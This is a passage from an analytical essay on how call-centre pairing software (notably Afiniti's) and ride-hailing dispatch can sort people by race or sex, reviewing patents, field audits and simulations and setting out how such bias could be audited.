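Becker's couples choose each other and bargain over what they produce, but callers do neither. This matters because the standard defence of the highest-scoring assignment is that a free market would also reach it. Koopmans and Beckmann found a set of rents that would lead everyone to the best assignment without a planner, as Núñez and Rafels recount in a survey. Prices could do the same for strong and weak agents. Suppose each sale is worth $100, which the caller and agent share. Replacing a weak agent with a strong one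 adds $10 to the average call from group A and $5 to the average call from group B. If strong agents charged $7 more per call than weak ones, A callers would pay it, and B callers would take a weak agent and keep the $7. Any price difference between $5 and $10 would have the same effect.

The software makes the same pairs as this market, but the B callers lose the better agent without getting the $7 in exchange.

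### Errors in the scores

Even when each pair's true score is simply the sum of two individual effects, estimates from small samples contain chance interaction effects, as the previous section explained. Shapley and Shubik note that when the scores are random numbers, there is generally one best assignment. So the software finds a single best assignment instead of a tie, and which one it finds depends entirely on the errors.

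An error that affects a whole group can reverse the separation. In the example where same-group pairs sell one point more, suppose the software estimates each of the four rates (A callers with A agents, A callers with B agents, and so on) from 1,000 past calls. About 22% of the time, chance will make mixed pairs look better. The software will then put every caller with an agent from the other group, which produces 20 sales per 100 calls, compared with 20.5 from random pairing. Shrinking the estimates towards the overall average makes the apparent advantage of mixed pairs smaller but doesn't reverse it, so the assignment stays the same.

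A company that cares only about sales has little reason to wait for better evidence. The software picks the right direction 78% of the time, so it averages 20.8 sales per 100 calls, which still beats random pairing. IPQwery's *Afiniti, Ltd*, a list of Afiniti's patent filings, includes a 2024 application for working out how much past data a call centre needs to validate a pairing model. That would show whether a model predicts well overall, but a model can do so without a small gap between two groups being real.

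Differences between individuals weaken the separation. Suppose callers in each group still do one point better with their own group on average, but individual callers vary around that average with a standard deviation of one point. The best assignment then puts 84% of callers with their own group instead of 100%. With a standard deviation of five points the figure is 58%, and with ten it is 54%, close to the 50% that random pairing would give. The pairing is the same whether these individual differences are real or errors in the estimates. But if they are errors with a standard deviation of five points, the company makes 20.6 sales per 100 calls, hardly more than it would with random pairing.

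*Testing Becker's theory of positive assortative matching* (2009) gives each possible couple a random payoff on top of the systematic one. Complementary traits therefore make like tend to pair with like, but exceptions are a normal part of the market. A positive log odds ratio indicates this tendency. If 58 of 100 pairs are same-group, 29 from each group, and the other 42 are mixed, 21 in each direction, the odds ratio is (29 × 29) / (21 × 21), or about 1.9. Random pairing would give 1, whose logarithm is zero.

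A system that sorts callers into a few crude categories that follow race can separate people by race more sharply than one with detailed records. Everyone in a category has the same score with a given agent, so individual differences don't make the groups' scores overlap.

### What limits sorting in practice

With one caller and one free agent, the software has no choice, but its options grow quickly as more agents become free. If each free agent is equally likely to come from either group, the chance that at least one is from the caller's own group is 75% with two agents and 97% with five. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because each same-group pairing leaves one fewer suitable agent for the next caller from that group.

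*Techniques for workforce management in a contact center system* (2023), another Afiniti patent, illustrates how the software's performance depends on how many callers it can choose from. When an agent comes free and ten callers are waiting, the software achieves 60% of its best performance. With twenty callers it achieves nearly 80%, and it peaks at fifty. The patent proposes holding a call back, up to a maximum time, until more callers or agents are available. It also covers staffing advice, which could mean employing fewer agents so that more callers queue. Both measures give the software more possible pairings, but callers may wait longer.

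When agents differ in strength, software that gives each caller the highest-scoring free agent will give a B caller a strong agent whenever one is free. To save strong agents for group A, the software has to plan for calls that haven't arrived yet. Kan and colleagues' method uses the expected share of calls from each type of customer to calculate what fraction of each type should go to each agent, then makes a weighted random draw when a call comes in. In one of their examples, one type of caller goes to one agent 89% of the time and to another 11% of the time. The method removes any pair with a fraction of zero from its list of preferred pairs.

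Shimer and Smith (2000), in *Assortative Matching and Search*, studied a related limit in marriage markets. Once people need time to find partners, complementary traits no longer guarantee that like pairs with like unless stricter conditions also hold. Similarly, an agent who is free now may be worth more to the company than a slightly better one who will be free in three minutes.

Waiting-time rules prevent separation over trivial differences in score. Genesys ranks waiting callers by a mix of predicted score and time in the queue. Suppose each second of waiting counts the same as 0.05 points of predicted sales. A caller with a one-point advantage then moves ahead of people who have waited up to 20 seconds longer. An advantage of a thousandth of a point offsets only a fiftieth of a second of waiting, so it almost never changes the order. Afiniti says its software follows the client's existing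 routing rules and service-level agreements, which are commitments such as how quickly agents will answer.

Equal workloads limit separation when the groups differ in size. If only 20 of the 100 callers belong to group A, all 20 get strong agents, but the other 30 strong agents have to take B callers. B callers then buy 16.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% under random pairing. Kan and colleagues contrast this balanced approach with performance-based routing, which sends more calls to the best agents. Balance protects weaker agents from losing calls, but it means the company can raise its total sales only by changing which callers each agent gets.

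### Callers who wait and callers who spend more

When 100 callers compete for 80 agents, the software also decides whom to leave out, and caller effects no longer cancel. Suppose 50 callers are in group A and 50 in group B, and A callers buy 21% of the time and B callers 20%, whichever agent answers. The highest expected total comes from serving all 50 A callers and 30 of the B callers. The other 20 B callers, 40% of their group, keep waiting or hang up. The company expects 16.5 sales, compared with 16.4 if it served callers at random.

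Heckman derives the same pattern for jobs. If workers outnumber firms, the least productive workers stay unemployed. In a call centre with more agents than callers and no workload rule, the lowest-scoring agents sit idle, including any whose scores are low because of customers' prejudice.

Inventors have designed queues that rank callers this way. *Method and apparatus for value-based queuing of telephone calls*, an older patent, describes a queue in which a call's place depends on its value to the seller. Afiniti's *Techniques For Hybrid Behavioral Pairing In A Contact Center System* covers a version in which higher-ranked callers are more likely to be picked next and wait less on average.

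Callers can also get too little service when nobody has ranked them. In an example from Kan and colleagues, one agent speaks French and German, two speak only German, and 60% of callers need French. When the software gives the three agents equal workloads, the French speaker runs out of time, and one type of French-speaking customer gets only a ninth of the service it needs. The inventors solve this by giving the French speaker 60% of all calls and the other two agents 20% each.

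Weighting customers by value makes agent effects matter again, even when every caller reaches an agent. If v(i) is the size of caller i's order, the software maximizes the sum of v(i) · s(i, j). With purely additive scores, this sum contains the term v(i) · b(j), which depends on both people and so acts as an interaction effect. Suppose strong agents sell to 25% of callers and weak agents to 20% in both groups, but orders average $200 in group A and $100 in group B. A strong agent then adds an average of $10 to an A call and $5 to a B call, so the software gives group A all the strong agents. The number of sales stays at 22.5 per 100 calls, while revenue rises from $3,375 to $3,500. The share of callers who buy goes from 22.5% in both groups to 25% in group A and 20% in group B, solely because group A places larger orders.

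## Call centres that pair callers with agents by predicted result

By January 2017 Afiniti's software was running in more than 150 call centres, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Ryan Knutson, reprinted in *How Call Centers Know A Surprising Amount About You* (Low, 2017). Fortune named the mobile network Sprint and the casino company Caesars among the users. Afiniti now names the phone companies AT&T and TIM as clients, and in October 2025 it announced an extension of the service to customers of Five9, another maker of call-centre software. The company's patents and brochures and the press coverage give enough detail to follow a call from the phone number to the agent, and to work out how a client could check the pairings for discrimination.

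### From a phone number to an agent

The software starts with the caller's phone number. *Afiniti Taps AI to Optimize Customer-Agent Pairing* (Kelly, 2017), a technology analyst's account, describes how the software used that number at the time. It found the caller's name and street address, then used the address to find census figures for the neighbourhood. It added data from credit bureaus, social networks and companies that track purchases and online behaviour. It drew on more than 100 sources, as well as the client's own customer files.

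A neural network used these data to assign the caller to a customer type. One queue often had more than 100 subtypes. A second model then estimated each on-duty agent's chance of getting the result the client wanted from this caller, based on the caller's type, the reason for the call recorded by the phone menu, and the agent's record. The software compared these chances and chose an agent within the centre's rules on waiting time and workload. This step now takes less than 50 milliseconds. Each day's results went into the next day's models.

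By Kelly's figures, the software has little data on each combination of agent and customer type. An agent takes about 700 calls a month, or 2,800 in four months, which averages 28 calls for each of 100 customer types. With so few calls, chance can easily outweigh real differences, so the software has to rely on the results of similar agents.

In 2017 the software could find similar agents through an optional 20-minute survey. The questions could cover hobbies, music, marriage, children, where the agent lived and whether the agent was male or female. Kelly adds that the software began estimating a new agent's chances as soon as someone entered these attributes. If a client used the survey, a new female agent's first scores could therefore depend on other women's sales records, including any sales they had lost to customers' prejudice.

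### The patent that lists race

*Routing callers from a set of callers based on caller data* (Xie and Spottiswoode, 2014), a patent owned by Satmap International Holdings, lists a wider set of usable data. For both callers and agents, the list includes gender, race, age, accent, nationality, ethnicity, area code, zip code, income and credit score. Xie and Spottiswoode applied for the patent in December 2008, and later Afiniti patents descend from the same original application.

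The inventors illustrate the predictions with two agents who might take the same caller. One is a single, 25-year-old white man who has fast internet at home and enjoys comedies, and the other is a married, 55-year-old Black woman.

| Predicted effect on the call | White man, 25 | Black woman, 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | 12% higher | 4% higher |
| Length of the call | 7% longer | 9% shorter |
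| Caller's satisfaction | 2% lower | 9% higher |

A company that wants sales would send this caller to the man, while one that wants short calls or happy customers would choose the woman. In the system the patent describes, a company can also combine several results into one score and choose how much weight each gets. Suppose only sales and call length count, and a 1% change in either matters equally before weighting. The man then gets the call only if sales carry more than two-thirds of the weight. A manager who moved a slider from "sales" to "cost" could change the race and sex of the agents some callers reach, without thinking about either.

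The patent also describes storing each caller's past results with different kinds of agent. These results might show that a caller is most satisfied with agents of similar gender, race or age, and the system could then deliberately sort on those traits by preferring such agents.

The company's inventors applied for a second patent on the same day in 2008. In *Separate pattern matching algorithms and computer models based on available caller data*, Spottiswoode and Chishti (2014) note that an area code gives statistical information on a caller's probable income, education, ethnicity and religion, and that the matching software may use it as a proxy. Their invention chooses a model according to how much is known about the caller. Callers for whom it has no data may go through the ordinary queue, so people who leave few commercial records could get a different kind of service.

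Neither patent proves that any call centre paired people by race. A patent can describe a system that nobody builds, and inventors have good reason to list every input they can imagine, because a broad description makes it harder for rivals to patent a variation. Xie and Spottiswoode say that a system can leave out some kinds of data, though their stated reason is to save computing power and storage. Their effect sizes are illustrations, not measurements. Their patent's claims, which define what others may not copy, refer to callers' "demographic and/or psychographic data" and don't mention race or gender.

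The patents show that Afiniti's inventors had considered race as an input by 2008 and knew that an area code could stand in for ethnicity, so the company can't plausibly treat the proxy problem as a surprise.

### The brochure that excludes it

In its February 2026 responsible-AI brochure, Afiniti rules out using protected-class data, agent surveys and data scraped from the web. The last two exclusions reverse practices from 2017, when agents could fill in a survey and the software used public social media posts.

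| Input | Patent filed in 2008 | Accounts from 2017 | Brochure of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's race or sex | Usable | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Agent's sex | Usable | Optional survey question | Excluded |
| Caller's location | Area code and zip code usable | Street address and census data | Phone number used; known proxies graded by risk |
| Social media | Any public database usable | Public posts used | Web-scraped data excluded |

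The brochure also describes how Afiniti deals with proxies. Before a system goes live, staff grade each item of data as low, medium or high risk for discrimination, and apply controls to those graded medium or high. The client vets and approves every item. Afiniti and its clients periodically test for bias, and Afiniti says it can configure the software to limit bias on chosen metrics.

A client could write these commitments into a contract and hold Afiniti to them. However, they are the company's own account of its procedures, without results. The brochure doesn't list the known proxies or specify how large a gap between groups would count as bias. Agent ID numbers and callers' phone numbers remain among the inputs. An ID number lets a model learn how customers react to one worker's sex and race, and a phone number contains the area code, which the 2008 application described as a guide to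 ethnicity. The controls may remove the area code, but a reader can't tell from the brochure.

Afiniti also says its randomised control group helps ensure that bias doesn't feature in the system. A control group can't do that alone, but it can reveal bias if someone adds race or sex to the records and compares the groups.

### Criticism in 2017 and the reply

Most public criticism of Afiniti stems from the Journal report. Joseph Turow, who studies digital marketing at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper, "There's a process of discrimination going on." He objected that companies were combining data that callers knew nothing about, and that this might help or hurt callers depending on who they were. Engadget's *AI might handpick your customer service rep* (2017) linked this concern to scores that callers can't see. Consumerist's *Calling Customer Service?* (2017) added that callers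 can't check whether the data are right, and that credit bureaus, one of the sources, are known for mistakes. Fortune asked whether people should be able to opt out or call anonymously.

Zia Chishti, Afiniti's founder and its chief executive at the time, replied that the company bought only data that were legitimately for sale, from firms such as Experian and Acxiom, and used only public social media accounts. He said the data stayed on the clients' systems. Chishti was addressing privacy, but Turow's point was that the software might treat some people worse, which it could do even if all the data were legal, public and accurate.

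The same report said Afiniti was working on facial recognition for shops, to identify customers at the door and send over the best salesperson. A face shows race and sex far more directly than a phone number does.

### Rival products

Mattersight, a Chicago company, paired callers with agents by personality. Its software analysed recordings of a person's earlier customer-service calls to give them a personality score, then used the score to choose who answered their next call. In 2017 Mattersight said it had scores for about 100 million Americans, and its users included the health companies UnitedHealth and CVS. Because the scores came from speech, they may have reflected accent and dialect, even if nobody intended this. The Week's *AI is so over* asked whether a company could use a caller's dialect or signs of distress in their voice to guess whether they might commit fraud or miss a payment.

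In an interview about personality-based routing, a vendor told Computerworld that its product improved whatever the client chose to measure by 5% to 40%. The Journal reported that companies using Afiniti said their sales closures rose by as much as 6%. Genesys and NiCE, whose products appeared earlier, build predicted scores into their own routing software. The audit described below would work for any of these products, as long as the client sometimes switches the scoring off.

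### Switching the software on and off

Afiniti charges according to how much its software improves results, so it has to separate the software's effect from other changes in the call centre. Chishti (2017), in *Techniques for benchmarking pairing strategies in a contact center system*, gives the example of a centre that sells to 20% of callers in one year, changes its routing, and sells to 30% the next. But the centre may also have retrained its agents or launched a better product. He proposes alternating between the software's pairing and ordinary routing within the hour, for example by using the software for eight minutes of every ten.

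Chishti's patent deals with several ways this comparison could go wrong. Callers who ring the minute a centre opens may be more urgent or more valuable than later ones, so the order of the on and off periods should vary. An 11-minute cycle also helps, because it starts at different minutes of each hour. In a centre open from nine to five on weekdays, if one cycle starts at nine on a Monday, the next to start at nine on a Monday comes 11 weeks later.

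The caller's arrival time can decide which routing applies. If someone calls at 9:04, during an on period, and no agent is free until 9:06, after an off period has begun, the caller still gets a predicted pairing. Otherwise, long waits would move callers from one comparison group to the other. A caller who rings again about the same problem can stay with the same kind of routing, so that the eventual result counts towards the method that produced it.

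According to the brochure, Afiniti marks each call as on or off before it receives any data on the outcome, so it can't relabel a call after learning that it ended in a sale. The client and Afiniti each calculate the results and then reconcile them. Afiniti states on a product page that the control group runs continuously.

A remaining weakness is that the strongest agents may begin an off period still busy with long calls the software gave them, which could make ordinary routing look worse than it is. Afiniti has a patent on correcting a related problem, in which one kind of routing uses agents less evenly than the other. An auditor could discard the calls from the first few minutes of each period and check whether the result changes.

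### Turning the benchmark into an audit

Comparing the on and off periods used to set Afiniti's fee can also show whether its software separates groups or treats one of them worse. Callers don't choose which period they call in, so callers in the two periods should be alike apart from chance differences. Xie and Spottiswoode describe the pairs that ordinary routing makes as "essentially random", so the off periods are a good baseline.

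The client first has to add group labels to its call records. Agents' sex and race can come from personnel files, but callers' race usually has to be estimated from their surnames and addresses (surname geocoding). The auditor should use the estimated probabilities instead of assigning each caller to the most likely group.

The auditor then compares the share of same-group pairs when the software is on with the share when it is off. The auditor needs no formula for random pairing, because the same agents are on shift in both cases. Next, the auditor compares each group's results with the software on and off. An invented example with equal numbers of Black and white callers shows why both comparisons matter.

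| Measure | Software off | Software on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of the same race | 52% | 57% | +5 points |
| White callers who buy | 20% | 21.2% | +1.2 points |
| Black callers who buy | 19% | 19.2% | +0.2 points |
| Gap between the groups | 1 point | 2 points | +1 point |

Overall, sales rise from 19.5% of calls to 20.2%, so the client gains nearly 4% and pays Afiniti its share. Both groups buy slightly more often with the software on, but white callers get almost all of the gain, and the gap between the groups doubles. Someone who checked only total sales, or only that no group had lost, would miss this.

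Sales are a poor measure of service, since a caller can buy something and regret it. The auditor should run the same comparison on solved problems, repeat calls and waiting time. Xie and Spottiswoode's patent allows a separate hold-time limit for each caller, which may depend on how much revenue the caller tends to bring in. A log of completed pairs leaves out callers who hang up while waiting, so the auditor has to add them. Afiniti's dashboards already report average waiting times and the share of callers who give up, so the client would only have to split these figures by group.

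Repeat callers can also distort the results. If the software pairs one group badly, people in that group will call back more often, and more of the calls in the on periods will be about their unsolved problems. Counting each caller once, under the routing that applied to their first call, avoids this.

The auditor also compares calls, sales and commission per hour for each group of agents with the software on and off. Personnel records make the group labels more reliable for agents than for callers.

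### How many calls an audit needs

The number of calls needed depends mostly on the change in the gap, which is calculated from four sale rates, each group's rate with the software on and with it off. If each rate is measured on n calls and about 20% of calls end in a sale, the variance of each rate is 0.2 × 0.8 / n, or 0.16/n. The variance of the change in the gap is the sum of all four, 0.64/n.

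For an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size d at the usual 5% threshold, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Since 2.8 squared is roughly 8,

n = 8 × 4 × 0.16 / d² = 32 × 0.16 / d²

For a change of one percentage point, d is 0.01 and d² is 0.0001, so the audit needs 51,200 calls in each cell, or 204,800 in all. That is four times as many as it takes to detect a one-point change in total sales.

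A centre with 200 agents who each take 700 calls a month handles 140,000 calls a month. If the software raises sales from 20% to 21.2%, a relative gain of 6%, the centre could detect it after about 35,600 calls, or eight days, by splitting calls evenly between periods with the software on and off. Detecting a one-point change in the gap between groups would take six weeks. A client could therefore have solid evidence that the software pays for itself long before it can tell whether one group is falling behind.

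Unequal numbers are common and make the audit longer. If one group makes up 20% of callers and the software is on 80% of the time, only 4% of calls come from that group while the software is off. The audit then needs 500,000 calls, which takes about three and a half months. Splitting the time evenly between on and off would cut this to 320,000 calls but lose some sales.

The second problem is wrong labels. Suppose two groups are the same size and the auditor identifies each caller's group correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the routing or the result. The measured gap is then only 60% of the true gap, so the auditor has to divide it by 0.6 and needs about 2.8 times as many calls, or roughly 569,000 instead of 204,800. If the errors do depend on the result, adding more calls will not fix the estimate.

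Sorting can be detected much sooner. With correct labels, detecting a rise in same-race pairs from 52% to 57% takes 3,200 calls. If 80% of the labels are correct, it takes about 8,900, which the centre in the example handles in two days.

All these figures are minimums, because calls in the same few minutes share agents and so aren't fully independent. A simple check is to shuffle the on and off marks among the periods within each hour a few thousand times, recalculate the result each time, and count how often chance alone produces a change as large as the real one.

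If the software is on 80% of the time, an individual agent who sells to 15% of callers when it is on and 20% when it is off would need between four and five months of calls to prove the loss.

### What the audit would miss

The audit measures only what the software adds to ordinary routing. If customers buy less from female agents in both on and off periods, the comparison will show no change, even though those agents lose income. The audit also misses harm that carries over from one period to the next. An agent who gets poor calls all morning may still be tired or discouraged when the software switches off, and one who quits because of low commission will be missing from later data for both on and off periods.

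People outside the company could run a rougher test by calling from different phone numbers and noting whether the agent sounds like a man or a woman. Suppose that when the software is on, one set of callers reaches women 60% of the time and another set 50%. If it is on for 80% of the day, the difference shrinks to eight points, and detecting it takes about 625 calls from each set. Obtaining numbers with believable purchase histories would be harder, because the software relies more on the record linked to a number than on the caller's voice.

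Limited searches found no independent audit of Afiniti's or Mattersight's pairing for racial or sex bias, no regulator's inquiry into it and no published test by a client. Clients have published sales figures. In a case study on Afiniti's website, as Kelly reported, T-Mobile credited the software with $70 million a year in additional sales. Some clients may well have tested for bias privately. Publishing evidence of a gap could help someone sue the company, and publishing even a clean result would tell customers that it had been sorting their calls.

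## Ride-hailing dispatch and what drivers do after it

A ride-hailing driver can turn a trip down, or accept it and then cancel on seeing the passenger's name, whereas a call-centre agent takes whichever call the software sends. If Black riders wait longer, the cause could be the dispatch software, the drivers or both, but most field tests have measured the drivers' behaviour.

### From request to pickup

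Batched dispatch software holds requests for a few seconds and picks the pairs with the lowest total waiting time, as in Uber's example of the two riders. It then sends each chosen driver an offer. If a driver refuses or ignores it, the software tries another driver, who is often further away.

According to Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026), location matters most in matching drivers with riders. Uber measures closeness by travel time, because a one-way street or traffic jam can make the closest driver slow to arrive. The software also considers whether a match avoids empty driving and whether the driver is likely to get another request after the drop-off.

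That last factor means a rider's destination can affect the wait. Suppose one free car is four minutes from two riders, one going downtown and the other to a district where few people request rides. Other things being equal, the downtown rider gets the car. If most people in that district are Black, Black riders will wait longer to go home, even though the software has no data on race. Uber doesn't say how much weight it gives to the next request, so the effect could be large or negligible.

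Long pickups can also make a shortage of drivers worse. Uber cites a 2024 paper by Juan Camilo Castillo, Dan Knoepfle and Glen Weyl, who call this problem a "wild goose chase". When few drivers are free, dispatching the nearest one to every rider sends some drivers on long, unpaid trips to the pickup. Some of them log off, and the remaining drivers have even further to go. Uber responds with higher prices and more careful matching. But software that avoids long pickups keeps riders who are far from drivers waiting, and in a segregated city those riders may mostly belong to one group.

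Drivers and riders can undo a match after the software makes it. Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2016), in *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies*, list four ways drivers can discriminate: avoiding certain neighbourhoods, declining or cancelling trips, giving low ratings, and taking needlessly long routes. A low rating from a biased driver can also lead unbiased drivers to decline the rider. Riders can cancel on drivers and rate them too. Rosenblat, Levy and colleagues (2016), in *Discriminating Tastes*, warned that riders' ratings may be an indirect route to employment discrimination.

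Drivers can discriminate only on what they know when they decide whether to take a ride. At the time of the audits described below, Lyft showed drivers a passenger's name and photo before they accepted, while Uber showed only the name, and only after they accepted. Uber now shows drivers what they would earn from a trip and, in most markets, the pickup and drop-off points before they decide, and says they can decline without penalty. A driver can therefore avoid a neighbourhood without learning who asked for the ride.

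### Audits of riders' waits and cancellations

In August and September 2015, Ge and colleagues sent eight students around Seattle on weekday evenings. Four were Black and four were white, with two men and two women in each group. The students followed seven fixed tours, rotating between UberX (Uber's basic service), Lyft and a taxi app. The researchers balanced the schedule so that race wasn't correlated with route or day. Each student photographed the phone's screen before requesting a ride, when a driver accepted, at pickup and at drop-off.

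In the Seattle test, requests from Black students took 16% to 28% longer to be accepted on both UberX and Lyft. On UberX, Black students also waited 29% to 35% longer for the car, while the estimates for Lyft were too imprecise to draw a conclusion. Since UberX drivers couldn't see a name before accepting, Ge and colleagues suggest that some accepted, saw the name and quickly cancelled, which passed the request to another driver. But the test compared different people using different accounts, and it couldn't isolate the step that caused the delay.

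The Boston experiment came closer to isolating drivers' behavior. Each tester requested rides under a white-sounding name and a distinctively Black one. UberX drivers cancelled more than twice as often when the name sounded Black. The difference was concentrated in thinly populated areas and among men, who were cancelled on three times as often under a Black-sounding name. On Lyft, cancellations didn't differ by name. Ge and colleagues suspect that Lyft drivers who wanted to avoid Black passengers had already declined their requests, and they found that Black men waited longer for a Lyft driver to accept.

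Despite the extra cancellations, riders with Black-sounding names in Boston didn't wait longer. Ge and colleagues attribute this to Boston's denser network of drivers, which meant that the software could usually find a replacement close by. Anyone who looked only at waiting times would therefore have missed the drivers' discrimination.

*The Equalizer*, in Transfers Magazine, describes a later, larger test in Los Angeles between October and December 2017. A researcher sent 18 students from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to hail more than 1,700 Uber, Lyft and taxi rides from two places on the same rail line. The students were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, aged 20 to 30, plainly dressed and rated at least 4.5 stars. Black riders waited 52 seconds longer than white riders for an Uber and 64 seconds longer for a Lyft. Uber and Lyft drivers also cancelled on Black riders four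 percentage points more often. Asian and Hispanic riders waited about as long as white riders, and the results didn't vary with the driver's race, sex or age.

Cancellations can't explain most of that delay. The average wait for a ride-hailing car was 5.6 minutes, so even if each cancellation had made a rider wait that long again, four extra cancellations per 100 requests would have added only about 13 seconds to the average. The other 39 seconds on Uber must have had other causes. Some drivers may have accepted and then dawdled, hoping the rider would give up, or the software may have offered the trips to drivers further away. The students recorded the total wait and any cancellation, so the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

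The racial gaps on Uber and Lyft were small next to those for taxis. Black riders who phoned for a taxi waited ten and a half minutes longer than white riders, and drivers cancelled on more than a quarter of them, compared with about 15% of white riders. Nearly one taxi request in five produced no ride, against four of 1,271 requests on Uber and Lyft. Ge and colleagues found a similar racial gap among students hailing taxis on the street in Seattle, where the first taxi stopped for white students nearly 60% of the time and for Black students less than 20% of the time.

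Jorge Mejia and Chris Parker tested drivers in Washington, D.C., in October and November 2018 by changing the names and profile pictures on requests to one large platform. *New research finds racial bias in rideshare platforms* (2020), a summary from their journal's publisher, reports that drivers cancelled about 8% of the time on under-represented minorities and 3% on white riders. They found no bias by sex. Drivers also cancelled more often on riders whose picture had a rainbow filter, a sign of support for gay rights. At peak times, when fares are higher, drivers cancelled less often on minority riders but not on riders with the rainbow filter. Mejia and Parker proposed that platforms send fewer requests to drivers whose cancellations show a pattern of bias, or award badges to those who rarely cancel on minority riders.

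People of Color in Tech's *Has Ride-Hailing Tech Reduced Discrimination Against Black Riders?* (2024) describes a Carnegie Mellon University study from the same year that simulated ride-hailing trips in Chicago before and after the pandemic. The researchers studied how much drivers' discrimination matters once the software has found a replacement driver. They estimated that at least 3% of drivers discriminate by race. If those drivers cancelled on every Black rider they were matched with, Black riders' cancellation rate would rise by about three points. If they cancelled on only half, twice as many drivers would have to discriminate to produce the same rise.

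In the Chicago simulation, drivers' bias caused almost no difference in average wait when rematching was fast. But Black riders still waited longer, because many live on the South Side, far from downtown, where drivers gather.

| Audit | Place and time | What differed between riders | Result for Black or minority riders | Step measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Seattle, 2015 | The tester | 29% to 35% longer wait on UberX | The whole process from request to pickup |
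| Ge and colleagues | Boston, published 2016 | The name on the account | Cancellations more than doubled on UberX | Drivers cancelling |
| Transfers Magazine | Los Angeles, 2017 | The tester | 52 seconds longer on Uber, 64 on Lyft; cancellations four points higher | The whole process, and drivers cancelling |
| Mejia and Parker | Washington, D.C., 2018 | Name and picture | 8% of trips cancelled, against 3% for white riders | Drivers accepting and cancelling |
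| Carnegie Mellon | Chicago, simulated | Race and home district | Bias adds almost nothing to waits; segregation adds more | Drivers and dispatch together |

The field tests date from 2015 to 2018. Drivers now get different information before they accept, and the rates may have risen or fallen since.

### The neighbourhoods that audits leave out

Researchers testing whether drivers discriminate have to send Black and white testers to the same places, because otherwise they couldn't tell a driver's prejudice from a shortage of cars. But this holds location constant, and location is the most important factor in Uber's dispatch. A system could make riders in Black neighbourhoods wait twice as long as riders in white ones and still pass every one of these tests, provided that Black and white testers on the same corner got the same service.

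Location doesn't always work against Black riders. Ge and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hughes and MacKenzie, who found that expected waits for an UberX in the Seattle area were shorter in neighbourhoods with lower incomes and more minority residents, even after adjusting for population and job density. The UCLA researcher analysed all 6.3 million Lyft trips in Los Angeles County from September to November 2016 and found that Lyft reached areas home to 99.8% of the population. Riders in low-income and majority-Black neighbourhoods took more trips each, while those in majority-Asian and majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods took fewer than those in majority-white and majority-Black ones.

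Those data count trips but don't include wait times. People without cars may put up with slow service because they have no alternative. Car ownership was the strongest predictor of how often people rode, and a 10% increase in the share of households without a car was associated with 7% more trips per rider.

Testing the dispatch software itself would require a record of each offer, including which drivers were free, how far away they were, whom the software chose and who refused. The companies hold that record. An outsider could run a partial test using one of the measures Ge and colleagues collected, the waiting time the app shows before the rider requests a trip. No driver has seen the request at that point, so drivers' reactions to that rider can't have affected the estimate. If Black and white testers on the same corner consistently saw different estimates, the software would be the likely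 cause. Comparing estimates between neighbourhoods would show the effect of location, including where drivers choose to work.

### Drivers with unequal incomes

Dispatch can make drivers' incomes very unequal even if every driver is equally good and no rider is prejudiced. Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, simulated taxis on a grid of streets for a 40-hour week, using New York taxi data to set realistic numbers of cars and passengers. The software sent the nearest free car to each request. All drivers worked the same hours and followed the same strategy.

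Bokányi and Hannák measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. When demand was lowest, the coefficient was 0.18 with five taxis per square kilometre, 0.32 with fifteen and 0.45 with twenty-five. A coefficient of 0.32 would result if half the drivers shared 82% of the income equally and the other half shared the rest equally. The coefficient fell as demand rose, reaching 0.01 when passengers wanted to travel 60% of the distance that the taxis could cover.

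Luck persists because each trip determines where the driver waits for the next one. A driver who drops someone off on the outskirts is rarely the nearest to a request from the centre. When most trips in the simulation led out of the centre, the coefficient stayed at 0.38 even at the level of demand that otherwise made incomes nearly equal. In that case, drivers who returned to the centre between trips earned more on average, and their incomes were more equal.

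Bokányi and Hannák accept that in their model such differences would even out over a long enough period. But drivers pay fees and bills by the week, and a bad week can push them into working unsafe hours. The simulation leaves out surge pricing, and real dispatch is more elaborate than sending the nearest car. The simulation's unlucky drivers are also a random selection, but if drivers from one group mostly live in outlying districts and start their shifts at home, nearest-car dispatch could turn bad luck into a lasting difference between groups. Bokányi and Hannák also tested a version that considers how much drivers have already earned, one of several proposals for equalising income.

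Some platforms deliberately favour certain drivers. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, analysed transactions from an unnamed leading ride-hailing company in Asia. In the city they studied, the company usually offered each request to drivers within three kilometres and gave priority to those with higher scores. A driver's score was the total number of points they had earned from their work over the past thirty days, and work at certain times of day earned more points per hour. The company showed drivers the formula and told them that a higher score meant higher priority.

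One driver's screen showed a score of 236.6, better than 66% of drivers in the city. At the average of 0.3 points per trip, reaching that score would require about 790 trips in thirty days, or 26 a day. A driver who made ten trips a day on twenty of those days would have about 60 points.

Favoured drivers earned 8% more per hour. They got more requests, waited less between them, and their riders cancelled less often. Research on American drivers had suggested that pay gaps could arise because some drivers choose better locations, are pickier about trips or drive faster. Chen and colleagues ruled out these explanations and attribute the difference mainly to the assignment rule.

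The dispatch rule favours drivers based on their hours, not their sex, so a ban on using sex in dispatch would not change its effects. But men and women prefer different schedules. In Chen and colleagues' model of the market, removing the rule would lead about a tenth of drivers to switch to flexible schedules. Those drivers would be 3.51% better off, with the gains going especially to young, male and local drivers, and riders would pay 7.79% more. Women are more likely to want flexible hours, so the present rule leaves many of them with lower pay or less convenient hours. But women who already work the favoured schedules would be more likely than men to lose from the change, so the overall effect on women is ambiguous.

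Evidence on race and drivers' pay is weaker. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a 2021 survey in which Chicago drivers reported their own earnings. Nearly 3,000 of the 7,021 responses were usable for most questions. Asian and Asian American drivers reported the lowest median pay, $12 to $13 an hour. In a regression that also included age, education, health insurance, working hours and time on the platform, race had the strongest association with pay.

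Liu and colleagues suggest that biased ratings could lower some drivers' earnings even if the platforms don't use race, but their survey couldn't separate discrimination from other causes of the gap. Drivers may work in different districts or at different times, and people misremember what they earn. Pay also rose with weekly hours, which could mean that platforms reward long schedules or that drivers who work more know the city better.

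### Scoring the safety of a pairing

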